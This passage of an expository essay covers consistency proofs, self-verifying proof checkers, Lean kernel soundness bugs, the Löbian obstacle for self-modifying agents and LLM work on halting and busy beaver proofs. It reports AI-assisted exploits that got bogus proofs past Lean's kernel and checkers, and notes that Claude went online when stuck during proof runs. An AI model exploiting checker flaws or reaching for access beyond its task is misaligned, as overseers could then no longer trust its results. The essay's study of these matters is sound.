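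This construction is compatible with the second theorem, but there is disagreement about whether it amounts to proving that PA is consistent. Artemov thinks it does, and that the usual statement of consistency, "C never halts", is too strong. PA's axioms are also true in unintended models, which contain extra "infinite" numbers, and in some of these models one of the extra numbers counts as a proof of 0 = 1. Such a number doesn't encode any actual proof, so he considers it irrelevant to consistency.

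But in the same models, every general statement in PA also covers those extra numbers. "*Odd* never halts" is one such statement, and nobody splits it into a series for that reason. When the variables in "C never halts" range over the ordinary natural numbers, as everyone intends, the statement means exactly that there is no proof of a contradiction.

There is also a much easier selector. Given x, it checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If x isn't, the selector outputs the trace of the check, which proves that it isn't. If x is, the selector uses the contradiction to prove "x is not a proof of 0 = 1" anyway. Grobner shows that this works for every system with a little more arithmetic than Q, without assuming that the system is consistent. So even PA with the false axiom "*Search* halts", which has an ordinary proof of its own inconsistency, has a selector proof of its consistency.

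Gadsby shows that PA has a selector proof that P never halts exactly when it has an ordinary proof of "if PA is consistent, then P never halts". When P is C, the second statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Treating a selector proof as a proof that P never halts is therefore the same as adding the consistency of PA as an axiom. As Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed, this also means PA has no selector proof that PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" is itself consistent.

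Artemov replies that the easy selector is a trick and that his own comes from a sound informal argument. He requires both the informal argument and its formal version, which certifies that the argument used nothing beyond PA. He correctly points out that the usual approach also depends on an informal judgement, since someone has to decide that "C never halts" fairly states consistency and that the same claim about a rigged version of C does not. But his informal argument relies on PA's axioms being true at each level of complexity, and anyone who accepts that already has a reason to believe PA consistent. A 2019 mailing-list post, also called *Provability of Consistency*, adds that logicians already knew that every proof in PA uses only a limited amount of induction, and that PA can prove each limited part of itself consistent.

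Artemov also says that his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI, but it is hard to see what it adds there. A program that has a particular proof can already use it, as Gödel noticed, and a selector proof doesn't let PA prove that all its future proofs are free of contradiction.

### Consistency up to a given length

Another way to weaken the claim is to limit the length of the proofs. For any number n, a consistent F can prove "no proof in F with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1", because there are only finitely many strings to check. Listing them all would be infeasible even for n = 1,000, since an alphabet of 256 characters gives more than 10^2,400 strings of that length.

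Pudlák found far shorter proofs in the 1980s. As Grobner explains, for PA and ZF their length grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The idea is similar to Artemov's selector. A proof with n symbols contains no statement longer than n symbols, so a definition of truth for statements up to that length is enough to show that every line of the proof is true.

Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also showed that the proofs cannot be too short. Let Kₙ be the statement "F has no proof of Kₙ with at most n symbols". Like "*Late* halts", it is true if F is consistent, but F can prove it only with a proof longer than n symbols. F also has a short proof that if Kₙ were false, there would be a contradiction of at most nᵏ symbols, for some fixed k. If F could prove in far fewer than n symbols that no such contradiction exists, combining the two proofs would give a proof of Kₙ with at most n symbols, which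 is impossible. So the length of a proof that rules out contradictions of up to m symbols must grow at least as fast as some fixed root of m.

These results come closer to Hilbert's aim than one might expect, since people only write proofs of limited length. But the proof has to get longer as the limit rises, and it cannot reassure anyone who suspects that F has a short contradiction, because F could then prove anything, including the bounded statement.

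### Adding consistency again and again

Turing's progressions of consistency statements, F₁, F₂, F₃ and beyond, prove every non-halting fact, but only through specially chosen lists of axioms. He also considered adding the reflection principle □S → S at each stage, and conjectured that some such progression would prove any given truth of arithmetic. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Feferman refuted this conjecture but proved it for a stronger principle, uniform reflection. For each property φ, uniform reflection adds the single axiom that for every number x, if the previous system proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. The weaker principle adds only a separate axiom for each x.

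The progressions don't need to be long. Pakhomov and colleagues show that if a program halts on every input, a progression using uniform reflection can prove this by the stage after all the finite ones, given a suitable ordering of the stages. They also show that for some statements of this kind, no ordering of the finite stages alone is enough.

The catch is the same as with Turing's lists, except that the order of the stages now carries the missing information. Let P be any program, and generate the stages like this:

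```
run P one step at a time
after each step, if P has not halted, add a stage above all the others
if P halts, keep adding stages below all the others, forever
```

If P never halts, the stages are in the order 0, 1, 2, and so on. If P halts, they descend forever, so the progression has no first stage to build on. In either case, PA can prove that this is an ordering, but not that it has a first stage. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that adding one more stage on top of a progression along any such ordering gives a system that proves the ordering has no endless descent. That system therefore proves that P never halts.

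The system proves that P never halts even if P does halt, in which case the system is inconsistent. So we can trust the proof only if we already know that P never halts. Feferman also found routes through the possible stages that each yield every truth of arithmetic. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* explains that identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

Progressions are more informative when they use an ordering that was not designed around the statement to be proved, such as the standard notation for ordinals below ε₀. Logicians can then measure a theory's strength by the number of stages needed to reach it.

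## Proof checkers that verify themselves or their successors

A proof checker is a program, so anyone who uses one to verify other programs has reason to want a proof that the checker is correct too. Jared Davis titled his 2009 doctoral dissertation *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem restricts only one of the several things "verify" can mean here, although the title sounds like something the theorem rules out.

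### Three claims about a checker

Let K be a checker for a formal system F. Someone who sets out to verify K might want to prove any of these claims:

- *Correct code*: K accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of F.
- *Fidelity*: if K accepts a proof of S, then an older checker would accept some proof of S, perhaps a much longer one.
- *True theorems*: every statement that the rules of F prove is true.

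A consistent F with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove that all its theorems are true, since that would imply its own consistency. Correct code and fidelity don't imply consistency. A flawless checker for an inconsistent system would rightly accept proofs of 0 = 1. Any new checker is faithful to an older one that implements an inconsistent system, because the older one accepts some proof of every statement. The second theorem therefore doesn't rule out F proving that its checker has correct code, or that a new checker is faithful to an old one.

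Proof assistants limit the code that must be correct to a small kernel, which checks every proof the rest of the software proposes. A thread on the Rocq forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, explains that bugs in the tools for finding proofs do no harm, since a correct kernel rejects the bad proofs they produce. The exception is code that corrupts the program's memory. Rocq users can write such code, and a proof about the kernel's rules doesn't cover the effects of that corruption.

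### How Milawa climbs from one level to the next

Davis's prover, Milawa, starts with a checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most primitive proof steps. He kept it simple enough for people to convince themselves, by reading and ordinary argument, that it works and that its theorems are true. Ten more checkers follow, each accepting new kinds of step. The last, Level 11, resembles a simplified version of the theorem provers ACL2 and NQTHM.

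One of the primitive rules is Cut, which derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. There is also an axiom ¬A ∨ A for every statement A. Suppose a new checker accepts one more kind of step, a *swap*, which goes straight from A ∨ B to B ∨ A. Level 1 has no such rule, but it can get to the same place:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ∨ B | already proved |
| 2 | ¬A ∨ A | axiom |
| 3 | B ∨ A | Cut, with A in place of C |

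The fidelity of the new checker follows by induction on the number of steps in a proof. Suppose every step so far has a Level 1 proof. If the next step uses an old rule, the same rule extends the Level 1 proof. If it is a swap, lines 2 and 3 extend it. The argument depends only on which proofs exist, not on whether A or B is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. Milawa's real levels add much larger steps than a swap, but the aim of their fidelity proofs is the same.

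Once Level 1 has checked a proof that Level 2 is faithful to it, the program starts accepting Level 2 proofs. Level 2 then checks a proof that Level 3 is faithful to Level 1, and so on. Davis first produced all these proofs with Level 11, before anyone had a reason to trust it. He then mechanically translated the proof about each Level n into one that Level n − 1 could check. If a bug in Level 11 had let through a bad proof, the lower level should have rejected the translation.

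The layers also keep the proofs to a manageable size. If each level's new steps stood for ten steps of the level below, a single Level 11 step would expand into 10^10 steps at Level 1. But the proof about Level 11 only has to be expanded into Level 10 steps, and only the proof about Level 2 has to be written in Level 1 steps.

Given a Level 2 proof of S, fidelity means that Level 1 can prove "there is a Level 1 proof of S", but Level 1 would need a reflection principle to infer S from this. Milawa's program therefore changes checkers through an instruction outside the logic, and the change is justified only if the Level 1 proof really exists.

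A consistent system can still prove a false fidelity theorem. PA with the false axiom "*Search* halts" is consistent but proves that it has a proof of every statement, so it proves the fidelity of any checker, including one that accepts 0 = 1. The switch requires soundness about halting, because "there is a proof of S" means that a certain search halts. Consistency would be enough if the fidelity theorem named a translation program with an explicit time limit and stated that its output always passes the old checker, because a consistent system that contains Q proves no false statement of that form.

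In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Davis used HOL4, another proof assistant, to extend the verification down to machine code. They proved that the 1,700 lines of Lisp in Milawa's kernel implement Milawa's rules, that only true statements can be proved with these rules, and that the machine code of the Lisp system running the kernel is correct. They could prove in HOL4 that Milawa's theorems are true because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

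### What other projects have proved

Proofs in Rocq and Lean are typed programs, so each system's kernel is a type checker. Two of the projects below verify such a type checker. The other two concern HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel is only about 400 lines long.

| Project | Main result | Proved in | Assumed without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light (John Harrison, 2006) | The rules prove only truths | HOL Light | A larger universe of sets, or nothing extra if the rules lose their axiom of infinity |
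| Candle (2022) | The machine code of a clone of HOL Light outputs only valid theorems | HOL4 | A universe of sets big enough to interpret the rules |
| MetaCoq, now MetaRocq (from 2020) | A type checker for a large part of Rocq's logic has correct code | Rocq | Simplifying a well-formed proof always ends |
| Lean4Lean (unfinished) | The main functions of a type checker for Lean have correct code | Lean | Several conjectures about Lean's rules |

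Harrison wanted to show that the theorems HOL Light proves are true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light can't prove this about itself, so he either weakened the rules under study or strengthened the system he was using. His proof left out the rules for adding definitions and covered a model of the kernel instead of its source code. Candle's developers addressed both gaps by writing a new system and compiling it with a verified compiler.

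MetaCoq assumes that simplification in Rocq always ends, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Rocq's rules simplify proofs step by step, much as one evaluates a program. A fully simplified proof of a contradiction would have to take a form that no proof can have, so if simplification always ends, Rocq without added axioms is consistent. Because the type checker has to simplify expressions, a proof in Rocq that the checker always halts would come very close to a proof in Rocq that Rocq is consistent. Matthieu Sozeau and his colleagues therefore took it as an axiom that simplification always ends.

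In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro avoids this problem by limiting his checker to 1,000 nested calls, after which it stops with an error. That is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A proof that the checker always halts without the limit was probably out of reach for Gödelian reasons, and in fact it doesn't always halt. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a proof whose simplification under Lean's rules goes on forever. This endless simplification doesn't make Lean inconsistent. In 2019 Carneiro had proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if, for every n, ZFC remains consistent with n "inaccessible" infinite cardinals added. Lean has since gained features that the 2019 proof doesn't directly cover.

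*Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) presents Carneiro's argument that no program can decide whether two expressions are equal under Lean's rules. For any program P, one can define a function f that unfolds once for each step P takes. Under a suitable (and contradictory) hypothesis, the rules make f(0) equal to a fixed value exactly when P halts. Lean proofs omit such equality steps and the kernel has to find them, so no kernel can accept every proof the rules allow. Verifying a kernel can therefore only mean proving that it accepts nothing the rules forbid.

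Carneiro has proved this for the four central functions of his checker. He has not yet proved it for the handling of inductive types, which define data by listing the ways to build it, or for the code that adds new definitions and theorems to the library, without which the checker is of little use. The formal work also exposed an error in his 2019 argument that an expression has essentially only one type. He still believes the claim and says the consistency result survives without it, but the proof about the checker needs it in some form. A 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, still lists open problems in the theory.

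### Faults in kernels

A *soundness bug* in a kernel lets it accept a false statement. Carneiro found one in Lean after trying and failing to prove a theorem. Lean stores with each expression a count that shows whether it contains unbound variables, in a field of fixed size. When the count overflowed, the code printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no unbound variables". A variable nested under 2^24 layers could therefore make the kernel treat two different expressions as equal, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers changed the code so that the program crashes instead. Carneiro's proof still relies on an assumption about this count that is strictly false, although no expression that violates it can arise in practice.

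AI models helped people find several more bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin discovered one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the release notes for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get any statement accepted. Such a program could already do that in cruder ways, and the bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest.

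Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that the kernel accepted. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fault concerned data types such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. The kernel processes such a type by building an auxiliary type, which omits any parameter the data never uses. The kernel therefore never checked the value a user supplied for that parameter, and a nonsensical value led to a proof of a contradiction. Lean's normal input route would have caught the bad value, so the exploit had to send the definition directly to the kernel, but this bug did get past comparator. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

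Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (10 August) list these two faults and three more soundness bugs, one of which could also get past comparator. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) described a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. Trail of Bits, a security firm, had found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The fault that let the proof through was in a function for cutting up strings, outside the kernel.

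The post-mortem attributes the Collatz bug to Lean's implementation, not its theory. The overflow was also clearly a coding mistake, and the other bugs, described as missing checks and clashing names, seem to be too. Sozeau and his colleagues reported a similar pattern for Rocq, whose theory is stable but whose implementation has had about one critical bug a year. Theories can also be faulty, as when Per Martin-Löf proposed one with a type of all types in 1971 and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from its rules.

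### What independent checkers add

An independent checker implements the same rules in separately written code. If two checkers have unrelated bugs, a proof that is wrong by accident is unlikely to pass both, but someone deliberately searching for a bad proof has a better chance of finding one that does. Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, though only in a version about a week old that had an unrelated bug in a different part of its code. The old nanoda checked the part of the proof that the official kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean's notice about the fault warns that its nature allows it to be combined with other checkers' bugs in this way.

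Checkers that share code or ideas also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Collatz bug affected Lean4Lean because its handling of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as not truly independent. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on test proofs, 97 of them invalid and 150 valid. In late November 2026, the official kernel, version 4.35.0, classified them all correctly. Lean4Lean rejected all the invalid proofs but also seven valid ones. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine, some apparently variants of the same program, accepted the same one.

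The test suite contains only known kinds of error, so a perfect score is little evidence that a checker is free of new ones. If the rules were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept the same contradiction. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prompted by the Collatz episode, notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

### The Gödel machine

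Milawa replaces its own checker, but a person chose the replacements in advance. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that would find its own improvements. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, surroundings and a measure of reward. One part of the program acts while another searches for proofs. When the search finds a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected reward than continuing to search, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can affect any part of the code, including the search.

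Schmidhuber proved that every such change is optimal in a certain sense, given the axioms. Waiting would let the program adopt any better rewrite that its search found later, so a proof that rewriting immediately is better already takes those rewrites into account. The guarantee can fail if the axioms are wrong, and Schmidhuber accepted that some useful rewrites have no proof.

A machine can justify switching to a faster sorting routine by proving that it gives the same results as the old one, and this proof does not involve consistency. Replacing the proof search is harder to justify, because the value of the new search depends on what it will later approve. The machine therefore has to reason about proofs that nobody has written yet.

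### Why an agent can approve only weaker successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In a simplified version of their setting, an agent has a goal G and a formal system T. It may take an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G", or b → G for short. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with a system T′. The successor's actions are not known in advance, so the agent needs a general argument:

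1. The successor does b only if T′ proves b → G.
2. If T′ proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So whatever the successor does leads to G.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code. Line 2 is a reflection principle for T′. If T′ is the same system as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves line 2 for a given b only if it already proves b → G. So if T proved line 2 for every b, it would prove b → G for every b, and the agent would be free to take any action. An agent with a useful T therefore cannot approve an exact copy of itself with this argument.

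The same limit applies to a successor that uses a stronger system. Suppose T′ proves everything that T does, and T proves that all the theorems of T′ are true. Then T proves that T′ is consistent, so T′ proves its own consistency and is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. T can prove that T′ has a contradiction by tracing the program that finds it. Since T also proves that T′ has no contradiction, T is inconsistent too. A consistent T can therefore prove that all of a system's theorems are true only if that system lacks some of T's theorems. An agent that reasons in ZFC could approve a successor that reasons in PA, but that successor could approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system.

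Having two agents check each other doesn't help. If their theories T and T′ each prove that the other's theorems are true, then T′ proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T proves that T′ proves this statement, so T also proves the statement itself, and therefore its own consistency.

The obstacle limits what the agent can prove in its own formal system. An engineer working in a stronger system can still prove things about the agent and its successors, so the result doesn't by itself support the claim that nobody can certify a self-modifying AI.

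### Asking only for fidelity

One reply is to borrow Milawa's condition and have the agent accept a successor if T proves that every theorem of T′ is also a theorem of T. T easily proves this about itself, so the agent can accept exact copies and faster checkers for the same theorems, and the theory doesn't have to weaken from one generation to the next.

The drawback is that the agent no longer derives its decision from its goal. It can prove that T proves b → G for each action its successor will take, but it cannot conclude that the action leads to G. The designers therefore have to build in the rule, relying on their own belief that T's theorems are true. This is a small extra commitment for designers who already relied on T to choose the agent's ordinary actions. T must still be sound about halting, as with Milawa, since PA with "*Search* halts" would approve every successor.

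The condition also rejects some successors that the designers might want. It excludes any with new theorems, such as a successor that adds the consistency of T as an axiom. It also excludes some faithful ones. One example is a checker that behaves exactly like a checker for PA until a search finds a contradiction in ZFC, and then accepts everything. If ZFC is consistent, this checker is faithful, but PA cannot prove that it is.

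### Descending chains of systems

Another approach accepts that each successor will be weaker and starts with a system strong enough to allow many generations. Starting from PA, one can add a reflection principle, then a reflection principle for the enlarged system, and so on 10^100 times. An agent using the last system can approve one using the system before it, and this can continue for 10^100 generations, more than any real agents would reach. Each generation loses a statement about the truth of another system's theorems, which ordinary tasks rarely require. This seems to me adequate for engineering but philosophically weak, since the number is arbitrary and the last agent can't approve any successor of the same kind.

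A chain can also go on forever. Benja Fallenstein described one in 2013, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. One way to build such a chain is to let Tₙ be PA with this axiom:

> If none of the first n strings is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, PA can check whether any of the first n strings is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, none of them is, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

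If ZFC is consistent, so is every system in the chain. Suppose some Tₙ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove this from a derivation of the contradiction. But ZFC also proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, Tₙ is consistent. To see this, suppose string k is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Then the axioms of Tₖ and all later systems are true, because their "if" clauses are false. So Tₖ is consistent, which makes the axiom of Tₖ₋₁ true, and so on down to Tₙ. Together these two results would let ZFC prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

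A consistent system can still prove false theorems, but consistency is enough for goals of the form "this bad state never occurs", just as it is for claims that a program never halts. Each agent can approve the next, but none can prove that every system in the chain, including its own, is consistent. The whole chain depends on the consistency of ZFC, which no agent in it can prove.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

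Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues took a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). They described a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. Its defining property is that no efficient strategy for buying and selling bets on the statements, at prices equal to the program's probabilities, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

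Such a program learns to give high probability to "PA has no contradiction of at most f(n) symbols" by about day n, for any computable f, however fast it grows. The probability it gives to the full consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, so the program never becomes certain of it.

It also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above p, is at least about p. With a sharp threshold, this would fail for the statement L, defined as "the later probability of L is below p", because L is false whenever its later probability is above p. The theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold, so that a probability very close to p counts only in part.

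Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the program never turns "my later self will believe S" into a proof of S. But the theorems describe only its long-run behavior, with no useful limit on how long that takes, so they guarantee nothing about a particular day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. The self-trust covers only later stages of the same program. An agent replacing itself with different code would still have to show that the new code deserves the same confidence. It would also need a theory of how to act on these probabilities, which the paper doesn't supply.

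## How AI systems judge whether programs halt

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text. It isn't a formal system, because it has no fixed axioms and can output a statement in one reply and its negation in the next, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to it directly. Which limit does apply depends on whether people rely on the model's verdicts, pass its proofs to a checker, or let it add new axioms.

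### Relying on the model's verdict

Suppose a model M takes the text of a program as input and always outputs "halts" or "never halts". If its random choices are fixed in advance, M is a program that always stops, so the argument against the halting decider H applies to it. A program q can run M on q's own text, then loop forever if M outputs "halts" and stop if M outputs "never halts". M is therefore wrong about q, although anyone can get the right answer by running M on q and reversing its output.

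The program q contains a complete copy of M. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, far more text than it can read at once. If a model has a fixed input limit, the theorem doesn't rule out correct verdicts on every program that fits, because there are only finitely many and a large enough table could hold all the answers. Such a model can't be right about all longer programs, though. If it reads only the first million characters, it gives the same verdict on two programs that differ only after that point, even if one halts and the other doesn't. The argument with q matters for a model that can open files and take notes without limit.

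Random choices don't help either. If M had a better than even chance of being right about every program, another program could go through all of M's possible random choices and output the majority verdict, which would decide the halting problem. So M is right at most half the time on some program. M can avoid errors only if it sometimes outputs "don't know", as the deciders for five-state machines do.

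### Passing the model's proofs to a checker

If a model's answers count only when a checker for a formal system F accepts their proofs, the correctness of accepted answers does not depend on the model's reliability. If F is consistent and contains Q, and the checker is correct, then an accepted proof that a program never halts is right. An accepted proof that a program halts is right if F is also sound about halting.

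This method gives no answer for some programs, because the model can establish only theorems of F. A program that tried every string in turn would eventually find proofs of all these theorems, so a better model finds proofs sooner but cannot prove additional theorems. For example, if ZFC is consistent, no model will find a ZFC proof that the 215-state machine runs forever. A stronger checker would help more than a better model. Lean's logic can prove that ZFC is consistent, so there is a Lean proof that the machine runs forever.

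### Letting the model adopt axioms

Now suppose an AI system A runs indefinitely, adds axioms whenever it judges them plausible, and announces each statement it accepts. If A gets no outside input, it is a program, and so is this one, which obtains its own text as D does:

```
run A
if A announces "the program with text me never halts":
    halt
```

If A made that announcement, the program would halt, and the trace of its run would refute the announcement. So if A's statements are consistent with Q, A never makes the announcement, and the program runs forever. This holds even if A follows no fixed axioms and has no good reasons for its choices, as long as some program produces A's announcements.

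A could avoid this by taking advice from people or from experiments. The argument would then apply to A and its sources together only if a program could reproduce the sources too. A could also withdraw statements. For example, a system could announce "P never halts" for every program P, run all the programs in parallel, and withdraw each claim if its program halts. Its verdict on each program would eventually be right and stay right, but there is no general way to tell whether a claim that still stands will later be withdrawn.

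### Verdicts and witnesses on competition programs

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues asked five models whether each of 2,328 C programs halts on every input. The programs came from SV-COMP 2025, an international competition for software verification tools, and 65.6% of them halt on every input. A model that answered that a program can run forever also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of program states that leads into a cycle the program can follow without end. UAutomizer, one of the competing tools, checked the witnesses. Models that answered that a program halts did not have to supply a ranking function or any other proof, so the study measures the quality of proofs only for non-halting.

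The competition deducts far more points for a wrong answer than it awards for a correct one. A correct "halts" earns 2 points, and a correct "can run forever" earns 1 if its witness is valid and 0 if it isn't. "Unknown" also scores 0. Wrongly reporting that a program can run forever loses 16 points, and wrongly reporting that it halts loses 32. With the categories of program weighted equally, the maximum score is 4,079.

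| System | Score (for models, from one answer) | Score when ten answers must agree | Valid witnesses among correct non-halting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – | – |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – | – |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
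| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

For the third column, the researchers drew ten answers for each program and recorded "unknown" unless all the verdicts agreed. Qwen's score rose from 225 to 2,895 because "unknown" replaced many heavily penalized mistakes. GPT-5 beat UAutomizer only with this procedure. The comparison is also loose because the models weren't official entrants, they ran on different hardware, and the study used only one witness checker, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers validates it. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how current models would do.

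GPT-5 was nearly always right about whether a program halts, but when it correctly reported that a program can run forever, UAutomizer rejected its witness more than half the time. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the required format; the rejected ones described cycles that UAutomizer could not confirm.

These failures were more common on longer programs. The programs for which GPT-5 gave a valid witness averaged 4,874 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those it judged correctly but with a rejected witness averaged 10,356. The non-halting programs it wrongly judged to halt averaged 13,492. Longer programs also tend to be more complicated, so Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the errors.

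They also tried a simpler kind of evidence on 40 short programs, asking for a formula that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. One of the programs amounts to this:

```
input x and y
while y > 0:
    if x < 0, set y to −x − 1
    otherwise, subtract 1 from y
```

If x is −3 and y starts above 0, the first round sets y to 2, and so does every later round. If x is −1, the first round sets y to 0 and the loop ends. The correct formula is therefore "x < −1 and y > 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct formula in 87% of attempts on the 40 programs and a valid graph in 80%, double its rate on the full benchmark. On 40 other programs, whose conditions involve products and squares, its formulas were correct 77% of the time. The usual mistakes were omitting a test that comes before the loop and describing only some of the inputs that cause an endless run.

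GPT-5 failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs (those in which several parts run at once), mostly by raising false alarms. It failed on only 1.3% of the largest group and on almost none of the programs that test simple loops, arrays or recursion. These results don't suggest that GPT-5 reached the theoretical limit, since somebody had already settled whether each program in the benchmark halts. For the same reason, the benchmark could not show how well models do on programs that nobody can settle.

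The programs were public before the study, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the models did well with the new formula format and worse on longer programs. The worse results on longer programs are weak evidence, since a model might also remember short programs better. Their evidence that renaming variables makes no difference comes from a different benchmark.

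### AI-written proofs about busy beaver machines

Busy beaver research supplies programs that nobody has proved either halt or run forever, and contributors normally accept a result as final only after a proof assistant has checked it. In February 2026, Tristan Stérin, who started the bbchallenge collaboration, reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the Rocq proof of BB(4). People had already divided the proof into lemmas, and the published solution was probably in the training data. Stérin disguised and shuffled the lemmas, and blocked internet access because the model had gone online when it got stuck in earlier runs. Only four of its proofs were identical to the originals. Many were shorter, although another participant in the discussion found that some of the reduction came from putting several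 commands on one line.

Another experiment in the same series is better evidence of original work. The model proved in Lean that a program no person had analyzed never halts, and it came up with its own intermediate lemmas. The program was written in Fractran, a language invented by the mathematician John Conway, in which a program is a list of fractions. It starts with the number 2, multiplies it by the first fraction in the list that gives a whole number, and repeats with the result. It halts when no fraction gives a whole number. For example, the program [3/2, 1/3] turns 2 into 3, then 3 into 1, and halts.

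Fractran has its own busy beaver numbers, with a program's size measured by counting its fractions and their prime factors. In March, Jason Yuen used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove that all 140 unresolved programs of size 21 run forever. This implies that the longest halting run for that size is 31,957,632 steps. BusyBeaverWiki called this result tentative at the time, but its page *Fractran* now lists size 21 as solved. According to the same page, 2,003 programs of size 22 were also unresolved. Claude produced Lean proofs that 1,997 of them run forever and 3 halt.

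The remaining three, called Fenrir, all reduce to the same question. Each keeps two numbers, x and y, starting at 0 and 1. At each step, x goes up by 2 if y is odd and down by 1 if y is even, and y grows to about 5/2 of its previous value. The program halts if y is even when x is already 0. Fenrir is very similar to Antihydra, which also halts only if an unpredictable sequence of odd and even numbers becomes lopsided enough. The model failed to solve a kind of problem that people cannot solve either, but as with Antihydra, that doesn't show that no proof exists.

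Turing machines with two states and five tape symbols have a similar history. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(2,5)* reports that in April 2026 the contributor mammillaria used Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, to formalize a problem's solution, which settled whether two of these machines halt. The contributor mxdys then used language models to transfer the result to Rocq and to formalize an argument that a person had already found for a variant of the problem.

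In the autumn, another contributor, prurq, produced a larger batch of Lean proofs covering 22 machines, 18 of them solved with GPT-6 and four with Aristotle. BusyBeaverWiki listed the results as unofficial on 9 October, and mxdys confirmed them in Rocq on 3 November, which left 37 machines unresolved. Fourteen of the 22 machines are close variants of one another, so the batch contained fewer than 22 distinct kinds of problem. Twenty of the machines run forever, and the other two halt after an estimated 7.3 × 10^28 and 5.6 × 10^53 steps. Those two runs are too long to write out step by step, so their proofs had to summarize many steps at once.

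### Rules for eleven unresolved machines

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge designed to find such summaries automatically. The system uses Google's Gemini models and starts from a machine's behavior instead of its instruction table. It first runs the machine for five million steps and looks for tape patterns that recur with different lengths, such as a block of 1s, a 0 and another block of 1s. The model then writes a short program that predicts the next set of lengths from the current one.

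A run from a blank tape may never reach the most important case. For Antihydra, a first guess based on the observed steps predicts a count of −1 in the situation where the machine actually halts. The model can therefore start the machine from a tape it chooses. If the rules predict every observed case, the model drafts and criticizes an informal proof of them, and then an agent has up to 72 hours to prove them in Lean 4.

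The researchers tried this on 1,094 unresolved six-state machines and 69 machines of other kinds. They obtained proved rules for 11 six-state machines with no published analysis and 15 machines that people had already studied. The rules for seven of the 11 came from a second stage, in which a system using the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash had access to all the earlier results and code.

One of the 11 machines reaches, after 74 steps, a tape that two numbers describe completely. The head is followed by a copies of "11", a 0 and b further 1s, with a = 0 and b = 9. From then on, the machine transforms the pair (a, b). If b is odd, say b = 2k + 1, the rule is

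$$(a,b) \to \begin{cases} (k-a,\; 6a+6) & \text{if } k > a \\ \text{halt} & \text{if } k = a \text{ or } k = a-1 \\ (a-k-1,\; 6k+9) & \text{if } k < a-1 \end{cases}$$

and there are similar rules for even b. The sequence begins

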